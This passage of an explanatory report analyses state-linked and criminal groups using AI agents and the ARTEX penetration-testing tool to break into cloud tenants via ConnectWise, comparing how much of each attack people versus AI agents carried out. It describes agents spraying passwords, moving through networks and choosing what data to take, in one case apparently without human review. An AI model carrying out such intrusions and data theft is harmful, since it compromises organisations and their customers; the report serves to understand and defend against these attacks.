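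Microsoft said that most of the group's targeting failed, but that the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". Arghire (2026), in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*, more cautiously wrote "some environments". Both phrases are vague about the number.

We can learn little about AI from the rate of 2,900 attempts a minute, because programs could send sign-in attempts that quickly long before language models existed. At that rate, a program could try each of the 2,250 tenants once in less than a minute.

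Microsoft's other measure of speed, the time from first targeting an organization to gaining privileged access, is more informative. In several attacks, Storm-0940 took under three hours. To do that, an attacker has to repeatedly check the result of each attempt and choose the next step, which ordinary scripts do badly. Greig's account doesn't include the group's earlier times for comparison.

Much of the campaign's effort was also wasted. On Sunday 11 October, Microsoft recorded more than 111,000 failed sign-ins. Some 48 accounts had more than 1,000 failures each, and nearly 98% of the activity produced a reply that the account was locked. A person would probably have moved on, because more guesses at a locked account are pointless.

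All those failures could also have alerted defenders. The security firm Arete notes that ARTEX is noisy enough to set off alarms, but so fast that defenders have little time to respond. In March, Microsoft had named operational risk as one reason attackers were holding back from agents. Storm-0940 evidently accepted that risk. A group that attacks hundreds of organizations can still succeed even if most of them notice, as long as a few react too late.

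The link to China depends partly on internet addresses. According to Greig, Microsoft matched addresses that ConnectWise had published with those in its own investigation of Storm-0940. AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* (2026) reports that ConnectWise's chief executive also thought a China-aligned group was responsible. That view relied on Microsoft's analysis as well as the company's own evidence, so it is only partly independent of Microsoft's.

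### Did Storm-0940 gain speed or skill?

Storm-0940 had been stealing data since 2021, well before ARTEX existed. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), the group usually got in by trying common passwords on many accounts or exploiting internet-facing applications. Once inside a victim's cloud, it added its own login details to existing applications so that it could return, and then copied email and other data.

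The attackers in the 2026 campaign used much the same methods, so they mostly gained speed. Microsoft described them as adding AI agents to their existing ways of working, and stressed that agents can work at weekends and try several routes into a network at once. A team of people would need shifts and more staff to do the same.

Without the agents, the group could still have attacked companies by its old methods, but probably fewer at a time, perhaps dozens instead of hundreds. ConnectWise is a partial exception because its applications already had access to many customers. Whoever controlled them could have tried all 2,250 tenants with an ordinary script. The agents would have helped more after a successful sign-in.

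Published software may have replaced some of the skill attackers needed. In 2025, GTG-1002 had to build its own framework for directing agents. A year later, Storm-0940 could use one that somebody else had published. Storm-0940 may have been able to build its own, but later groups that use published frameworks might not be.

### Which decisions did people make?

The table compares what Anthropic, Sysdig and Microsoft have published about the most important decisions in three of the attacks. It leaves out Storm-3168 because the published details mainly cover what the stolen accounts did.

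| Decision or task | GTG-1002, 2025 | JADEPUFFER, 2026 | Storm-0940 and ConnectWise, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | People | Unknown | Unknown, though probably people |
| Getting the first access | AI, after a person approved | AI for the first server, unknown for the database server | Unknown for ConnectWise's application identities |
| Moving further in | AI, with a person approving the use of stolen passwords | AI | AI agents helped, but the division of work is unclear |
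| Checking the results | People | Apparently nobody | Unknown |
| Deciding what to take or destroy | AI sorted the data, a person made the final choice | Apparently AI | Unknown |

The evidence on the largest of these attacks has the most gaps. Anthropic ran the model that GTG-1002 used, so it could read the operators' requests and see where they gave approval. Microsoft mostly saw what reached its customers' systems, where a sign-in by an agent working alone looks the same as one a person approved.

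The most important unknown is how Storm-0940 got control of ConnectWise's application identities. AsiaOne reports that the group used the AI tool to compromise ConnectWise. IntelFusions says the group used ARTEX to reach customers after acquiring the identities, which leaves open whether agents helped to acquire them. If people acquired the identities themselves, they did the most valuable work in the attack, no matter how many sign-ins the agents made afterwards.

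Somebody also had to see that the pump maker's backup provider was worth attacking because it could give access to thousands of other firms, even if the pump maker itself might not interest a spy agency. An AI agent might be able to work that out in 2026, but nothing published about Storm-0940 indicates that one did. The sectors Storm-0940 attacked, from defence to think tanks, look like they were chosen by people who wanted particular kinds of information.

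People may also take over once the agents have finished. Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 handed its access to other teams, which could then keep spying on the victims. A measure of the human share that stops at the first data theft would leave out these teams' work.

### ARTEX spreads

Other groups were moving in the same direction before Microsoft wrote about Storm-0940. In August, Talos, Cisco's team for tracking attackers, described a criminal group that was shifting from AI-assisted scripting to what the team called "semiautonomous" attacks. ReversingLabs reports that the group's targets included government, media, technology and gaming organizations.

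ARTEX had also turned up in attacks on South Korean and Japanese financial institutions. On 8 October its developer announced that the tool would get no more public updates and its code would no longer be open. The developer said the tool was for learning, research and authorized testing, and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it.

On 5 November, Microsoft described attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for exposed application passwords. Agents then used the applications to act inside the organizations that owned them. Unlike in the ConnectWise case, the public account connects ARTEX to the search for initial access. The attackers still needed someone to have carelessly exposed a password, but the agents could search far more places than a person could.

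The next day, Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reported that Storm-3358, a financially motivated group, had been using ARTEX against financial organizations since October. Storm-3358 and Storm-0940 are both among the six ARTEX users Microsoft listed on 25 November. Microsoft said the main uses were exploring networks, attacking passwords and other login details, and exploiting web applications. These are mostly ways of finding a way in, so they don't show that all six groups let agents run attacks to the end.

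Still, Microsoft's statement that it had not seen large-scale use of agents was clearly out of date by then. If Storm-0940's campaign began in September, the statement had remained accurate for about six months.

The developer's decision to close ARTEX's code probably came too late to stop this, because people who had already downloaded it could keep using it with whatever model they liked. Arete wrote after the ConnectWise attack that it was tracking about 4,100 internet addresses that might be hosting copies, though some could belong to companies testing their own defences.
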